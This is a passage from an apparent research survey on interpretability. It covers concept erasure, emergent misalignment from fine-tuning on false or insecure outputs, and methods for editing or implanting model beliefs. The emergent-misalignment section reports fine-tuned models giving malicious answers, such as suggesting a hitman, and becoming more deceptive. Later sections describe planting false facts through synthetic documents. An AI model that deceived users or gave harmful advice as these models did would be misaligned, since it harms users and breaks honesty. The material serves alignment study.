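The first eraser meets the theorem's guarantee. In the data used to fit it, pleasant statements average 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1.6 = 0, and unpleasant ones also average 0. Without noise, a probe can still decode truth perfectly, because every true statement has a positive score. But the margin is only 0.4 where truth and sentiment agree, compared with 1.6 where they differ. With a noise variance of 0.1, a probe would misclassify about 14 per cent of pleasant truths. The contaminated truth probe described earlier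 misclassified unpleasant truths instead.

On balanced data, sentiment reappears after erasure with its sign reversed. Pleasant statements score −0.6 on average and unpleasant ones 0.6, and the score's correlation with pleasantness is −0.51. The eraser created this negative correlation, but a researcher might conclude that the model itself associates truth with unpleasantness.

He and colleagues prove that this conflict is unavoidable whenever the two properties are correlated. Suppose no linear probe can predict sentiment from the whole dataset. Then any linear score whose average differs between true and false statements must also have different averages for pleasant and unpleasant statements with the same truth value. Their formulas for the remaining separation contain the factors 1 − β and 1 + β, where β is the share of pleasant statements that are true minus the share of unpleasant statements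 that are true. In the toy model, β is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the factors are again 0.4 and 1.6.

The reversal also appeared in real data from chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the erased concept was the presence of a chest tube, a common treatment for the condition. About 88 per cent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 per cent of those without. Before erasure, a linear probe detected treated cases more easily than untreated ones. After LEACE, treated cases became harder to detect, and the probe's overall AUROC fell from 0.907 to 0.731. A small neural network's AUROC fell only from 0.918 to 0.897, so most of the information about the diagnosis remained in nonlinear form.

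The remedy is to fit the eraser to a crossed design, as in the last column of the table. Where that is impossible, a researcher who has both labels can remove only the differences in sentiment among true statements and among false statements. In the toy model, this also leaves truth intact. The version by He and colleagues raised the linear probe's AUROC on the X-rays from 0.731 to 0.865, and hardly changed how well an attacker who knew the diagnosis could detect a tube. The gain depends on a strong correlation between the two attributes. For weakly correlated attributes of the celebrity photographs, the new method reduced the linear probe's performance very slightly more than LEACE did, perhaps because it can remove two directions instead of one.

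After either remedy, sentiment in ordinary text is still partly predictable from truth, because 80 per cent of the true statements there are pleasant. This predictability comes from the correlation in the text rather than a flaw in the eraser, and removing it would hide truth as well.

### Preserving one concept while erasing another

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, propose a method called SPLICE that protects a second concept explicitly. If P is the matrix that transforms the activations, it must satisfy

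P Cov(x, s) = 0 and P Cov(x, t) = Cov(x, t)

The first condition prevents linear probes from predicting sentiment, and the second keeps the covariance between the activations and truth unchanged. SPLICE uses the transformation that meets both conditions while changing the activations least.

The team tested it on sentences about professions, where a language model predicts "he" or "she" as the next word. They wanted to remove stereotypes (a plumber is probably a man) but keep facts (a waitress is a woman). The table shows how much a one-unit increase in each score multiplies the odds of "he". A value of 1 means no effect.

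| Model and method | Stereotype | Fact |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, unaltered | 3.59 | 15.71 |
| Llama 2 7B, LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B, unaltered | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B, SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

SPLICE kept more of the factual information than LEACE did, but it still changed how much the models relied on facts. Llama 2 relied on them considerably more than before, and Llama 3 considerably less. All the stereotype values are below 1, so the altered models slightly favoured the pronoun that goes against the stereotype. This could be the same overcorrection as in the toy model.

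In the toy model at ρ = 0.6, SPLICE turns the truth coordinate into (t − 0.6s)/0.64, so pleasant truths score 0.625 and unpleasant ones 2.5. SPLICE restores the average strength of the truth signal by amplifying what LEACE leaves, but unpleasant truths still have four times the margin of pleasant ones. More generally, He and colleagues point out that protecting the covariance with one concept does not resolve the conflict.

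Holsteg and colleagues prove that two projections that remove the same directions lead to identical predictions once a researcher refits an unregularized linear classifier. SPLICE can therefore help only when whatever reads the activations stays fixed, or when the new probe penalizes large weights. The rest of a language model stays fixed, so SPLICE could still be useful for testing how erasing sentiment affects answers to factual questions. However, the published language-model results come from the last layer, and the team reports that SPLICE sometimes fails in the middle layers, where researchers have found many truth directions.

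A perfect eraser would also prevent nonlinear probes from recovering sentiment, but this would not remove the conflict. If truth and sentiment are correlated, activations that are completely independent of sentiment but still carry information about truth will reveal something about sentiment to anyone who knows the truth value. This can happen even when the two are uncorrelated. For example, if the activations record only whether truth and sentiment match (true and pleasant, or false and unpleasant), they reveal nothing about sentiment on their own, but a later layer with access to the statement's truth value can work out whether it is pleasant.

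Belrose and colleagues also doubt that anyone can build a general nonlinear eraser that does little damage. In the worst case, a network could store a concept in something like an encrypted form, which would make it very hard to find and remove.

### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have erased sentiment and then tested probes for truth or morality, though several come close. Khan and colleagues removed emotion directions, but checked only how well the model labelled sentiment. Cho's team reversed a moral direction and tested judgements of grammar and price. Ying and colleagues erased one kind of truth and tested the others.

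A good test would fit a sentiment eraser at every layer and token, using statements in which sentiment varies independently of both truth and morality. Researchers would first confirm, on new statements, that neither linear nor nonlinear probes can recover sentiment. They would then test for truth and morality with probes trained before the erasure and new ones trained after it. If the old probes fail but the new ones work, the information is still there but is encoded differently. Erasing an unrelated concept, such as tense, would show how much damage erasure causes in general.

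Overall accuracy would not be enough to judge the result. In the toy model, the flawed eraser leaves truth perfectly decodable, and only separate scores for pleasant and unpleasant truths show the harm. The probe for truth should also use more than one direction. Vicidomini found that a full linear probe beats a single truth axis by a wider margin when the model has learned fewer of the facts. A test that uses only that axis could therefore miss damage to truth information outside it, or make damage to the axis look like a loss of all truth information.

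Erasing sentiment will probably do less harm to truth than to morality. Factual statements such as "Smallpox killed millions" are easy to write in all four combinations of true or false and pleasant or unpleasant. If a model stores truth and sentiment separately, an eraser fitted to such statements should do little harm to truth. Sentiment and morality are much harder to separate. Cho and colleagues call moral scenarios "inherently valenced", and even in the sentences they wrote to separate the two, pleasantness and morality had correlations of 0.57 and 0.67. In the toy model, an eraser fitted to such sentences would leave pleasant good acts with 33% to 43% of their original margin. At a correlation of 0.95, which may be more typical of ordinary moral examples, only 5% would remain. Moral probes could then fail in a noisy model even if it stores the two concepts at right angles.

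Erasure could also help test whether Reblitz-Richardson's directions for the moral foundations share only a component for emotional intensity. If the average cosine between the directions stayed near 0.26 after a researcher erased intensity, the shared component would more probably be moral. The researcher would have to erase whether a text is emotional at all, not just whether it is positive or negative, because sentences about loyalty and betrayal differ in sentiment but are both emotionally charged.

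### Would anything moral be left?

Even if an eraser removed all valence from a moral representation, it would be unclear whether what remained was still moral. Philosophers who follow David Hume trace moral judgement to feelings of approval and disapproval and might expect little to remain, while those who follow Kant base it on reason and would expect much more to survive. The answer also depends heavily on what counts as valence, because researchers use the word for at least three things that an eraser might remove.

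The narrowest kind of sentiment to erase is the pleasantness of the circumstances. A market trader who keeps a customer's overpayment on a sunny, profitable day has still done something wrong. Erasing the pleasantness should not change a model's verdict, though more accurate moral ratings would be welcome. Emotional wording seems to distort those ratings. In Saim and Jiang's tests of Llama 3.1 8B, adding a negative emotion to a description lowered the rating by 0.52 on average, and adding a positive one raised it by 0.92. When they excluded relief and remorse, these effects grew to 0.98 and 1.24. An eraser might remove much of this bias. Remorse is harder to handle because it is unpleasant but can count in a person's favour. An eraser should remove its unpleasantness but keep the fact that the person regrets the act.

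Valence can also mean how an act feels to those it affects. Kicking a dog is worse than kicking a ball largely because it hurts the dog. A model that could no longer represent that pain would lack information relevant to the moral judgement, so its moral accuracy should fall. This drop would not show that the model confuses morality with pleasantness.

In its broadest sense, sentiment is evaluation itself, the difference between good and bad of any kind. Without it, a model might still recognize that a case is a moral matter, or that it involves a broken promise, but not whether this counts for or against the act. Liga and colleagues found a direction for recognizing that something is a moral matter. In all 14 models, adding it to prompts ending in "is a matter of" raised the probability of moral words by 6 to 39 percentage points. But this direction also carries some evaluation. Its cosine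 with their direction for acceptable conduct ranged from −0.01 to −0.47, and adding it to prompts that asked for a verdict without using the word "morally" made the verdict more negative for every kind of phrase, including those about harvests.

A direct test should therefore erase only pleasantness, narrowly defined. The examples used to fit the eraser could vary the weather, the narrator's mood or how well the day is going, while keeping the act, the motive and the harm to others the same.

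## Does training a model on falsehoods change its values?

Training a model to give false answers can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations, even when the answers are as harmless as a wrong sum. This may be because language models represent truth as a kind of goodness, so training against one also trains against the other. But the model may instead be learning to act like someone who confidently gives wrong answers, and such people are often careless, joking or dishonest.

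### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is broadly bad conduct that results from training a model on one narrow kind of bad output. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of 6,000 examples. In each example, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without any warning. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband. For GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about 50 per cent.

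The models trained on insecure code also did worse on TruthfulQA than models trained on secure code. Insecure code contains no false claims about the world, so training on bad conduct in one area seems to have made the models less truthful in others.

### Harmful and harmless falsehoods

According to a summary by Betley's team, Turner and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. The models then gave misaligned answers up to 40 per cent of the time. Because the advice was both wrong and harmful, we can't tell whether the falsehood or the harm caused the misalignment. Training on wrong answers to arithmetic and trivia questions is a better test, because those answers are false but harmless.

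Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight subjects, including health, law, maths and science. Wrong answers in each subject caused a similar degree of misalignment, while correct answers to the same questions caused none. Some wrong science could be dangerous, but most wrong maths seems harmless.

In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) studied harmless falsehoods in more detail. They told a model to answer questions wrongly, then rewrite each answer three times to make it worse. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and removed the instructions before fine-tuning. For example, a mildly wrong trivia answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, while a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico.

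Qwen3.6 27B gave misaligned answers to 4 per cent of unrelated questions after training on the mildest maths errors, and to over 60 per cent after training on the worst. Its general abilities stayed largely intact. Errors in trivia, cooking and sports followed the same trend. The less the model had believed the training answers beforehand, the more misaligned it became, with correlations above 0.8 in magnitude in every subject.

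The 4 per cent figure may just be an effect of unusual training data. Gupta and colleagues found misalignment rates of 5.9 per cent after fine-tuning a model on aesthetic preferences and 4.5 per cent after using scatological ones. The models and graders differed, but a rate above 60 per cent clearly needs another explanation.

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, where they fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets. On the eight questions that Betley's team used, the average misalignment rate was 18 per cent after wrong financial advice, but zero after wrong maths and after insecure code. Because insecure code is also harmful, this result doesn't clearly separate harmful falsehoods from harmless ones. The training may have been too gentle, since its learning rate, which sets the size of each update, was a fifth of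 the one in *Knowingly Wrong*. Still, the financial advice did cause misalignment under the same conditions, so harmful falsehoods may affect a model's other behaviour more easily.

Training on wrong maths did make the models more deceptive. Domingues and colleagues measured eight kinds of misbehaviour and scored each change as a share of the largest possible increase, much as Siu and colleagues did for steering. After training on wrong maths, the score for deception was 0.31, a rise of roughly 14 percentage points from an average rate of about 54 per cent. The deception test pressures a model to contradict a fact that it has learned or that the prompt supplies. Harmless falsehoods therefore made the models more likely to assert falsehoods elsewhere, but did not make them give malicious answers to the eight standard questions.

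Deception was also partly separate from other misbehaviour across the whole study. One component explained 77.5 per cent of the variation in how the eight behaviours changed, so they mostly rose together. A second component, mainly deception, explained another 9.8 per cent. In Gemma 4 31B, the average score for deception was 0.43, while the average over all eight was 0.08. But the AI graders were not very reliable on deception. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, one grader scored 0.44 against a human annotator and the other scored 0.36.

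### Why would the effect spread?

One proposal is that different kinds of bad training push a model along a shared misalignment direction. According to Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models trained on different harmful datasets ended up with nearly the same direction in the residual stream. In a later paper, the same group argues that models learn a general tendency to misbehave more easily than one limited to a single subject. If the proposal is right, any broad misalignment caused by harmless falsehoods should lie along the same direction as misalignment caused by harmful ones. But the proposal doesn't predict which data will push a model along that direction.

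Persona vectors, the directions for character traits that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025, provide some indirect evidence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) defines two of the traits: "evil" means actively seeking to harm people out of malice, and "hallucination" means making up facts to appear more knowledgeable. *Knowingly Wrong* reports that Chen's team found that maths problems with invalid solutions made models more evil. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues measured eight traits and found that dishonesty, overconfidence and machiavellianism increased most in all four of their subjects. This is consistent with a shared direction, but a more direct test would compare the shifts caused by wrong maths and by bad medical advice.

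Wang and colleagues propose that fine-tuning changes the character a model plays. A model learns about many characters from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens a character that gives such answers, which helps the model predict the new examples but also brings out the character's other habits.

They looked for such characters by using a sparse autoencoder to find features in GPT-4o that became more active after training on wrong answers. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded to toxic speech from morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other strong features responded to sarcasm. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*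 (2026). Steering with a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

On this account, the effect of a harmless falsehood depends on what sort of speaker would say it. Suppose careless speakers are ten times as common as malicious ones. Small slips make up 20 per cent of a careless speaker's answers and 10 per cent of a malicious speaker's. Absurd answers make up 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent. After n answers of one kind, the odds that the speaker is careless rather than malicious are

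10 × (p_careless / p_malicious)ⁿ

where each p is how often that speaker gives such an answer. Five small slips make the odds 10 × 2⁵, or 320 to 1 in favour of carelessness. Five absurd answers make them 10 × 0.1⁵, or 10,000 to 1 in favour of malice. A model that learns in a similar way would become much more misaligned after absurd answers than after small slips, even if neither kind harms anyone.

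This fits the rise from 4 to over 60 per cent in *Knowingly Wrong*, but less well with Wang and colleagues' finding that subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of the reason may be that they graded absurd or satirical answers as incoherent, and models trained on obviously wrong answers produced more of these. A subtle error with convincing technical detail may also suggest a skilled deceiver.

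Cho and colleagues' untested conjecture is that the training instead changes or reverses overlapping directions for different kinds of value. If truth is one of those values, training on any falsehood should somewhat damage a model's morals, and so should training on bad grammar or bad taste. The misalignment caused by training on aesthetic preferences is consistent with this, but Gupta and colleagues say their result can't distinguish between possible mechanisms.

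Other evidence counts against a simple version of the conjecture. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, the interference ran only from morality to grammar and price, so training against a non-moral value would probably have little effect on morality. Wang and colleagues also found that adding the toxic feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but did not make it less accurate. Adding a different feature, for sarcasm and satire, did increase factual errors. If one axis controlled both truth and goodness, the toxic feature should have affected accuracy too.

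*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticizes explanations that treat models like people. It proposes studying how similarly the model represents its training data and other text. On this view, training on harmless falsehoods would affect a model's moral conduct to the extent that the model represents the two similarly, whether or not it has anything like a character.

### Does it matter whether the model believes the falsehood?

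Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that misalignment comes from a model asserting something it does not believe. To test this, they chose 12 facts for which Qwen3.6 27B strongly preferred the true version, and taught it a false version of each in two ways. For one dataset, they told the model that wrote the answers to assert the falsehood and never admit that it was false. For the other, they gave that model a description of a world in which the falsehood was true, including its consequences. They removed these instructions before fine-tuning.

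They measured the belief that survived training with a truth probe:

m = (average score for true statements − average score for false statements) / σ

where σ is the spread of the probe's scores on unrelated prompts. Among the models trained on the instructed falsehoods, m had a correlation of 0.96 with misalignment, excluding an outlier about Pluto. The models that still represented the truth most clearly behaved worst. The coherent story caused less misalignment than the instructed falsehood for 11 of the 12 facts, and usually left the model representing the false version as true.

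This makes more sense if dishonesty damages a model's values than if falsehood itself does, because both datasets teach the same false fact. Dishonesty is usually wrong even when it does no further harm, so wrong sums may not be morally neutral even if they are harmless.

However, the two datasets differ in more than belief. The instruction to conceal the falsehood may have left traces of deception in the answers, and a simple classifier based on word counts could tell the datasets apart. The persona vectors could not explain the difference, because the two datasets scored similarly on hallucination, dishonesty and manipulativeness, though both scored higher than their true counterparts.

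The truth probe results also conflict between experiments. In the experiments with five levels of wrongness, worse training answers made the probe less able to distinguish those answers from the truth, while misalignment rose. In the experiments with single facts, misalignment was highest where the probe could still distinguish false answers from true ones well. The researchers describe both patterns as internal inconsistency, but they infer what the model still believes from its multiple-choice answers in the first case and from the probe in the second. The claim would be stronger if one measure of belief predicted misalignment in both sets of experiments.

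### What if the bad answer has a good reason?

A model trained on bad output might learn that falsehood is good, or that it is a malicious speaker. Including a reason for the bad output in training can help distinguish the two. If the model only learned to value bad answers, the reason should make little difference. Betley and colleagues tested this by training models on the same insecure code, but with users who explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Neither these models nor models trained to comply with harmful requests became broadly misaligned. The table gives misalignment rates on ordinary questions for these experiments and those on false answers.

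| Assistant's behaviour in training | Harmless content | Harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| Gives what the user asked for | Secure code or correct advice: almost none | Requested insecure code or help with harmful requests: little or none |
| Gives a bad answer without saying so | Wrong maths: 0 to over 60% | Insecure code: 0 to about 50%; bad medical, financial or sports advice: up to 40% |

Whether the assistant misleads the user seems to matter more than whether the content is harmful. The comparison is rough because the models, training and graders vary, but Betley and colleagues kept the code the same and changed only the user's request.

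Giving a legitimate reason for insecure code in the training prompts does not fully prevent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) retested models trained on insecure code that had been requested for legitimate purposes. When a prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class, as some of the training prompts had, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time. Models trained on secure code gave almost none with the same prompt. The rate was much lower for GPT-4o, at 0.3 per cent.

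They found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 obviously wrong answers to harmless trivia questions. The training included an instruction saying that the model answers trivia wrongly but responds truthfully and helpfully to everything else. Training with this kind of instruction, called an inoculation prompt, generally prevented misalignment in later conversations that left it out. When the researchers included it again, the model gave misaligned answers to about 12 per cent of questions if it had written the wrong trivia answers itself, and about 22 per cent if another model had written them. None of the test questions were trivia, so the instruction called for truthful, helpful answers to all of them. The model had apparently learned to associate the instruction with a worse character than the one it described.

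Training data can even cause misalignment without containing anything false or harmful. Betley and colleagues told a model to be evil and had it continue number sequences, then trained GPT-4o on the sequences without that instruction. The sequences often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. The resulting model gave misaligned answers, especially when questions had the same format as the training examples. This misalignment could come from a change in the model's character, but not from a reversal of true and false, because number sequences make no claims.

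### Does good conduct make a model more truthful?

There is less evidence on the reverse effect. Domingues and colleagues trained control models on good answers, mostly to the same prompts as the bad ones. The average deception score was −0.114, a fall of roughly 5 percentage points. But many of the good answers were factually correct, so the result may only show that training on truth in one subject makes a model more truthful in others.

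Wang and colleagues retrained a version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. About 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated the misalignment, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. All the other kinds of bad behaviour they measured also declined, although some did not quite return to normal. This shows that good examples can repair a misaligned model, but not that they make an ordinary one more truthful.

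Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model then gave misaligned answers to some questions about fishing or the sea, but none to ordinary questions. It was as accurate as the original on TruthfulQA, whereas models that became generally misaligned after training on insecure code scored only 47.4 per cent. The model therefore stayed both truthful and well behaved on ordinary questions. The researchers did not test TruthfulQA with references to fish, so we don't know whether the model also becomes less truthful in the contexts where it becomes misaligned.

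A cleaner test of the reverse effect would train a model on good acts that involve no factual claims or honesty, such as sharing food or helping a stranger carry a heavy bag. If the model then answered factual questions more accurately, examples of honesty in its training data could not explain the improvement.

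## Can a belief be edited without touching values?

A belief edit should change some moral judgements and leave the rest alone. A model edited to believe that lobsters feel pain should judge boiling them alive more harshly, but its judgement of shoplifting should stay the same. Researchers can stop a weight edit from moving activations along a known value direction at the edited layer. This makes unwanted changes less likely, but it doesn't rule them out.

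### Two routes from belief to value

The harsher judgement about boiling lobsters comes from inference. The model's moral standard is still that causing pain needs a good reason, but it now applies to one more animal. The change should extend to related cases, such as how a restaurant kills its lobsters, but not to acts unrelated to lobsters or pain.

Editing a belief adds something to the model's activations, and the addition may point partly along a value direction. If the model makes a similar addition when it reads about a shoplifter, it will judge the shoplifting more harshly for no good reason. Moral judgements should sometimes change in response to new facts, so only a leak of this kind counts as entanglement.

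One can tell a leak from an inference by asking whether a sensible person who learned only the new fact would change the judgement. Sometimes the answer is unclear. Someone who learns that shops insure their stock might reasonably become a little more lenient about shoplifting, and someone who concludes that nobody has free will might reconsider almost every judgement of blame. Experiments on leaks should therefore use facts with narrow implications.

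### Changing a belief through context

The easiest way to change a model's belief is to state the new fact in the prompt. The weights stay the same. Attention copies information from the statement to later tokens, and the effect ends when the statement is no longer in the prompt.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* examined how context affects truth probes in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. The prompts gave a premise, such as "Four children are playing in some water", followed by a hypothesis, such as "The children are wet". The premise generally changed the probes' outputs for the hypothesis. Moving the premise's activation along the truth direction also appeared to move the hypothesis's activation along it, so models may use this direction when they draw conclusions. They could draw moral conclusions the same way, such as inferring "boiling lobsters is cruel" from "lobsters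 feel pain". However, irrelevant premises often changed the probes' outputs too, so context can affect unrelated beliefs as well as unrelated values.

Context may also change how a model represents truth. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, gave statements to four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, with and without a relevant passage, and told the models to support or refute each one. For each statement, they subtracted the activation just before a false response from the activation just before a true one. They then measured the angle between this truth vector with the passage, v_c, and without it, v_n, and the ratio

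r = |v_c|² / |v_n|²

The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in early layers and most similar in the middle ones, though never identical. In later layers, the angle between them levelled off or grew again. The angle was larger when the passage contradicted, rather than agreed with, what the model had learned in training. Passages also tended to lengthen the vector. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, r, which compares squared lengths, was above 1 for seven of the eight datasets. For one set of geographical claims it was 1.18, so the vector was about 9 per cent longer.

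A rotation could matter for values because adding context might leave a truth direction no longer perpendicular to a value direction. A 30-degree rotation could raise the cosine between them from 0 to as much as 0.5, although a random rotation would hardly change it in a space with thousands of dimensions. Adarsh and colleagues did not measure any value directions.

The angle between the two vectors may not be specific to truth either. The true response to a given statement is either to support it or to refute it, and the passage doesn't change which. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would therefore reverse both vectors and leave the angle unchanged. The angle shows how context changes the difference between preparing to support a statement and preparing to refute it, whether or not the statement is true.

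### Editing one weight matrix

A more lasting approach is to change the weights that store a fact. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). It edits the feed-forward block of one layer, the part that processes each token separately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) describes the steps. Let k, the key, be the block's internal activity at the last token of the subject, such as "Eiffel Tower", and let W be the weight matrix that turns k into the block's output. ROME searches for an output v that would make the model give a new answer, such as Rome instead of Paris. The change it needs is

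δ = v − Wk

and the simplest edit that produces this change is

ΔW = δkᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying ΔW by k gives exactly δ, so the edited matrix outputs v. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) notes that ROME also uses covariance statistics from a larger body of text. These statistics alter the edit's effect on other inputs, but the output for k still changes by δ.

Let m be a value direction of length 1, such as moral goodness. The block adds its output to the residual stream, so the edit shifts the readout along m by

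mᵀΔWk = m · δ

For another input k₂, the shift is

mᵀΔWk₂ = (m · δ)(k · k₂) / (k · k)

The edit therefore directly shifts an unrelated judgement only if it has a component along m and the new input overlaps with the edited key. For example, if m · δ is 3 and the overlap is 0.1, the readout for a sentence about shoplifting moves by 0.3.

ROME does not prevent δ from having a component along value directions. According to *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), ROME chooses v to maximize the probability of the new answer, while sampling some inputs whose outputs should stay the same. Its objective has no term for value directions.

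Removing the leak takes one subtraction:

δ_c = δ − (m · δ)m

Since m · m = 1, the corrected edit satisfies m · δ_c = 0. The more the belief and value directions overlap, the more the correction weakens the belief edit. Suppose that δ has length 10 and points along b, a direction of length 1 that represents the new belief. If the cosine between b and m is c, the original edit has a component of 10c along m, and the correction reduces the component along b from 10 to 10(1 − c²).

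| Cosine between b and m | Leak before correction | Left along b after correction | Length of corrected edit needed to restore 10 along b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 9.1 | 10.5 |
| 0.7 | 7 | 5.1 | 14.0 |

The correction removes less than a tenth of the intended change at a cosine of 0.3, and almost half at 0.7. The researcher can compensate with a stronger edit, but that is more likely to disrupt the model in other ways.

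The correction can also remove part of the intended edit. If the new belief is that a teacher was cruel rather than strict, the evaluation may be part of the fact. If the belief is more purely descriptive, such as that lobsters feel pain, later layers can still derive the moral conclusion from it.

### What the correction does not guarantee

Correcting an edit with a badly measured m can introduce a moral shift that the original edit did not have. If the true m is perpendicular to b, the edit needs no correction. But if moral goodness and the belief had a correlation of 0.6 in the examples used to find m, the estimate tilts towards b and is proportional to m + 0.6b, as in the earlier toy model of truth and sentiment. Using this estimate to correct an edit of length 10 along b leaves 7.4 along b and adds a shift of −4.4 along m, so the model would rate acts as morally worse.

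The leak may instead come through other value directions. Cho and colleagues suspect that models represent morality redundantly, in which case removing one direction would not be enough. A researcher can remove several, but the losses along b add up. Removing six value directions at right angles to one another, each with a cosine of 0.3 to b, would leave only 4.6 of the original 10 along b.

Later layers can also change the value readout even when the edit is perpendicular to m. They typically normalize an activation before using it, so each component's normalized size depends on the activation's total length. Suppose an activation has length 20 and a component of 6 along m, and the edit adds 10 at right angles to both the activation and m. The component along m is still 6, but its share of the length falls from 0.30 to 0.27. Later layers might also use the new belief in nonlinear ways that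 no single direction captures, just as they can use a concept that linear probes no longer detect.

### Protecting inputs with AlphaEdit

Instead of restricting what an edit adds, one can restrict which inputs trigger it. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, collect the keys of facts they want to preserve in a matrix K₀, using about 100,000 facts from Wikipedia. They then find the null space of K₀, which consists of the input directions that those keys do not use. If P is the matrix that projects onto this space, any edit multiplied by P leaves the preserved facts alone:

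(W + ΔWP)K₀ = WK₀

In practice, the null space includes directions that the keys use very slightly, so the protection is approximate.

AlphaEdit protects chosen inputs, while the correction for m protects a chosen output direction. One formula can do both. If the columns of M are value directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, a single edit becomes

ΔW = (I − MMᵀ)δ(Pk)ᵀ / (kᵀPk)

The factor I − MMᵀ removes the value components from the output, and P stops the edit from responding to protected inputs. Dropping the first factor gives a simplified form of AlphaEdit, and using only one value direction with no protected inputs gives the earlier correction.

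Protecting inputs can keep an edit from changing a model's answers to chosen moral questions, even if the researcher doesn't know m. The researcher could add the keys from a set of moral questions unrelated to the new fact to K₀. If the edit changes only one layer and K₀ includes the key of every token in a question, the layer's output for that question stays the same, and so does everything the model computes from it, even nonlinearly. This offers no guarantee for questions unlike those in the set. The researcher should also leave out questions about boiling lobsters, because the new fact ought to change those answers.

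The published results show that AlphaEdit's protection can be limited. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3 8B assigned a higher probability to the new answer than to the old one in 98.9 per cent of cases, compared with 65.7 per cent for an earlier method, MEMIT. But accuracy on closely related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) got nearly the same figures in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*.

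They also found that the method failed on two newer models, Gemma 2 2B and Phi-3, which preferred the new answer only 45 and 49 per cent of the time. They suspect that it failed in Gemma because a normalization step rescales the block's output before it reaches the residual stream. That rescaling would also undermine the correction for m, because m · δ would no longer measure the actual shift.

After about 5,000 edits, Llama 3 8B scored much lower on a test of which requests to refuse. Its reading comprehension also collapsed, so the edits probably damaged the model in general rather than changing its values specifically.

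### Training on synthetic documents

Weight edits also tend to produce shallow beliefs. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* reports that changing a model's output about the Space Needle does not change its output when prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark. Such an edit could easily fail to change the model's judgement about boiling lobsters and still unintentionally change its judgement about shoplifting.

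Training on synthetic documents often works better. An AI model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts that take the new fact for granted, and the researcher trains the target model on them. In plain gradient descent, this changes a weight matrix by a sum of many rank-one edits, one for each token. The researcher therefore has no single δ to correct and has to look for leaks by comparing activations before and after training.

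*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared training on synthetic documents with prompting and AlphaEdit, mainly in Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, from plausible news to gravity following an inverse cube law. Document training used 40,000 synthetic documents per claim, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. AlphaEdit mostly failed to make the model use the claims in related tasks. Prompting succeeded, but the model often stopped supporting the claims when another model argued against them. After document training, it usually kept supporting them, except for some of the most implausible ones.

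The team also examined what the model believed by training a standard truth probe on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge. Whether the claim was implanted by prompting or document training, the probe usually classified it as true and the original fact as false. The standard probe therefore could not distinguish a belief the model would defend from one it would soon give up.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts together in Llama 3.1 8B. They trained probes to separate true from false across these and 20 untouched facts, leaving out one fact at a time for testing. The probes still detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they missed all those about events after the model's original training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

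The probe may have relied on the style of the documents, so detection does not prove that the model disbelieved them. The synthetic texts contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages, and part of the probe responded to how normal a text was. Style could also cause an edit to affect values. Documents about lobsters' pain could easily be full of outrage and sympathy, and a model would learn that tone along with the fact. The researchers did not test beliefs about values.

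In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) report that training Qwen3-8B on documents about one fact also weakened its ability to tell real things from invented ones. They instead train a single model on documents about thousands of facts, putting the relevant fact before each document in a marked part of the prompt. The model then tends to treat any new fact placed there as true.

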